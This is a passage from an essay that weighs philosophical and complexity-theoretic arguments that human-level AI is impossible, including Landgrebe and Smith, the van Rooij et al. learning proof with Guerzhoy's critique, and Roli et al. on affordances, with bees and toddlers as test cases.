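Rapaport disputes the premises that emulation is the only way to build human-level AI and that no adequate model is possible. He argues against the first that an AI needs only to fall within the range of human intelligence, not to match a particular person. We judge a self-driving car by whether it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers, not by whether it ever crashes. He thinks, against the second, that an incomplete model may even be necessary, because a mind that tried to take in everything would have no time to act.

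To the second, Rapaport replies that what present methods cannot do may still be logically possible. Landgrebe and Smith argue against any future method by saying that it would require a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and points out that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. He compares the whole argument to a proof that no ladder can reach the moon, which does not rule out getting there by rocket.

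Landgrebe and Smith answered Rapaport, Simon and other critics in a symposium on their book in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*. They deny that perfection plays any part in their argument. In their view, people cannot build even an adequate approximate model of a complex system. They give the example of a foraging parrot that meets a new situation and deals with it without trial and error. They write that nobody understands how the parrot does this, so nobody has any idea how to build something that does the same.

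They trace the limit to human mathematics, which they say can describe regularities but not irregularities, and they suggest that this restriction is almost certainly biological. That is a considerably different argument from the one in their book, where they chiefly mean mathematical impossibility, which doesn't depend on the limits of human brains. A biological limit on what mathematicians can work out is an empirical claim about people. It would be a serious obstacle if people had to write the model themselves, but training finds weights that nobody worked out.

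Landgrebe and Smith would reply that a trained network also captures only regular patterns. They may be right, but only experiments can show how much of the behaviour of a bee or a toddler is regular enough to learn.

Another of their replies fits badly with the premise that emulation requires a predictive model. Responding to two other contributors who had taken them to mean that a machine must have a mathematical model of its behaviour, they say that a machine needs some way to be tested, but not necessarily a mathematical one. Their example is the tyres of cars and aeroplanes, whose braking by friction they say has no mathematical model. If engineers can build and test a tyre without such a model, they might be able to do the same with a robot.

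Their argument also led them to predict, as Rapaport quotes them, that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. The number of possible conversations is indeed enormous. If there are 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, there are a trillion possible conversations after four turns.

But a network doesn't need an example of every conversation if it can learn patterns that apply to new ones. Language models now converse on most subjects well enough to pass for human in some tests. Landgrebe and Smith maintain that these models understand nothing and only react to what users type. They may be right about understanding, but their argument from the number of conversations was about giving appropriate responses, and the models' performance counts against it.

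### Whether machine insects are impossible too

Landgrebe and Smith's claim about crows does not settle whether software could model insects, but their reasons extend beyond vertebrates. In their reply to critics, they write that the limits on modelling apply to all natural systems, including all organisms. A bee's brain uses energy from food, changes as the bee learns, and responds to its surroundings. If complexity alone prevents an adequate software model of a crow, it should also prevent one of a bee.

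This makes the argument easier to test, because scientists have modelled parts of insect brains in detail. Experiments have confirmed predictions from both the equations for path integration and the simulated fly brain. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that these models cover only narrow abilities, which they accept machines can have. But then their argument rules out only a machine with a general ability to deal with new situations, not one that does each particular thing a bee has been shown to do.

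They use the philosopher Max Scheler's definition of intelligence, under which an animal behaves intelligently if it responds appropriately to a situation that is new to it, suddenly and without trial and error. Bhambore's bumblebees may meet this definition if most of them took the ball to the right compartment at the first attempt. If the bees do meet it, the argument implies that no robot will ever pass the ball test intelligently in this sense, so a robot that did would be a counterexample.

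### A proof about learning from examples

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical proof aimed more directly at machine learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to show that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the time or resources needed grow impractically fast as the problem gets larger.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real laboratory. She can draw as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that does slightly better than chance. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, quotes the condition the program has to meet:

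probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here *s* is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, B_s is the set of behaviours acceptable in *s*, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The vertical bars mean the number of behaviours in a set. The last term, ε(n), is the margin by which the program has to beat chance. It can shrink as the situations get larger, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of their size, *n*.

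If there are 200 possible behaviours and ten would be human-like in a given situation, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², the program has to succeed only 5.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of doing so isn't negligible. A proof that nobody can reach this goal is more impressive because the goal is so weak.

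The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem that computer scientists already believe to be intractable. It works roughly like this:

1. Take a puzzle that consists of strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The challenge is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara published a proof in 2022 that this is intractable in general.
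2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. If a short program gets every label right, her method should find one that beats a coin, and fresh examples will confirm that it does. If no such program exists, the method must fail.
4. Her method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. Since nobody can do that, her method cannot exist.

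If all the steps held, nobody could count on producing human-like behaviour by training on examples of it, however good the data. This result would be closer than Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion to claim 4, because it concerns learning rather than software in general. It would not rule out other methods, such as copying the wiring of a brain.

### The trouble with arbitrary data

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that the proof fails at the step that applies Dr. Ingenia's method to the puzzle. The method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, and it might do this very well yet fail on arbitrary strings of zeros and ones. Van Rooij and colleagues use the same symbol for both kinds of data, and their appendix requires the method to work on any distribution from which a computer can quickly generate examples.

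A proof that no method can learn every possible rule leaves open whether a method can learn the rules bees actually face. Suppose each flower has 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is blue, and whether it has sugar depends on all 20 through a scrambling rule like those used in cryptography. Changing any one feature would change the answer unpredictably, and there would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible flowers. A bee that had visited a thousand of them would know almost nothing about the next. Real flowers are more predictable, and if blue ones usually have sugar, a bee can learn that from a few visits.

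Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. Nothing in its mathematics is specific to people, so its steps would also "prove" that no program can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, which neural networks have done since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning the trivial task of telling bright pictures from dark ones. He argues that the theorem shows only that some functions are impossible to learn in practice, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

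Many intractable problems have easy cases. For example, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through a set of towns, but if the towns all lie along one straight road, a driver can just go from one end to the other. To show that human behaviour is a hard case, van Rooij and colleagues would need to describe it mathematically and prove that it lacks the kind of structure that makes a case easy. Guerzhoy claims only that they haven't shown it to be a hard case, not that it is an easy one.

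He considers repairing the proof by using human behaviour that can't be learned from examples. People can encrypt a message with a secret key, for instance, and no program could learn to predict the result without the key. But a machine that can't guess the key could still be human-like, because another person couldn't guess it either. To repair the proof, someone would have to find behaviour that is both unlearnable and important.

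Any repaired proof would also have to account for the assumptions engineers build into their networks. Neerlandistiek (2024) summarises the theorem as applying "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but practical machine learning relies on such assumptions. Image-recognition networks, for instance, are often built on the assumption that a cup looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. This makes many possible rules harder to learn but makes real photographs much easier to recognise.

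Toddlers are another difficulty for this argument, because they learn to behave like the people around them from a few years of examples. If the theorem applied to every learner, it would rule this out, so toddlers must start with assumptions that suit the task. Evolution supplied those assumptions, and nothing in the theorem shows that engineers couldn't supply others that work. The theorem also describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger, whereas a toddler's brain has a particular size. Even if the theorem is valid, it would take actual numbers to show that a brain of this size is out of reach.

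In an article that Radboud University publicised in 2026, van Rooij and Guest still call AI systems "decoys" that cannot realistically approximate human cognition, and they cite their earlier work in support. They could be right about today's systems even though the proof does not show that the gap is permanent.

### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in 2022 that only organisms can find and exploit new affordances, the opportunities that objects offer to an animal with a goal. A screwdriver can turn screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, prop up a window or scratch someone's back. Nobody can write a complete list of its uses, because new ones appear with new goals and new surroundings. They argue that an algorithm cannot deal with such uses because it can work only with possibilities that someone has defined in advance. They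 conclude that general intelligence is impossible for AI in its present, algorithmic form.

This argument covers insects. A bumblebee that uses a ball as a step has found a new use for it, which Roli and his colleagues say algorithms cannot do. If their premises held, no robot running an algorithm, whatever its training, could find a genuinely new use for the ball.

They are probably right that nobody can list every use of a screwdriver. The disputed premise is that a program can find only uses someone could have listed. A pocket calculator can add two numbers that nobody has added before, because it has a rule for addition and not a list of sums. A robot could similarly find new uses by trying actions and checking whether they bring it closer to its goal. With 30 basic movements, it would have about 590 trillion (30¹⁰) possible sequences of ten. In one of them, it might push the ball under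 the ring and climb up, though no programmer wrote "use the ball as a step".

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to climb a ramp onto a box and ride the box over the hiders' walls, which nobody had taught them to do and the researchers had not expected. But this took hundreds of millions of rounds, so it is poor evidence that a machine could find a new use for an object as quickly as a bee does.

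Roli and his colleagues could answer that the simulation's rules already allowed the ride, so the programs only explored a space that people had defined. No programmer could write out such a list of rules for the real world, but a robot in a real room would not need one. The room would determine what happened when the robot pushed the ball, as it does for the bee. The robot's design would still fix its movements and sensors, but an individual bee also has to find new uses for things with the body it has.
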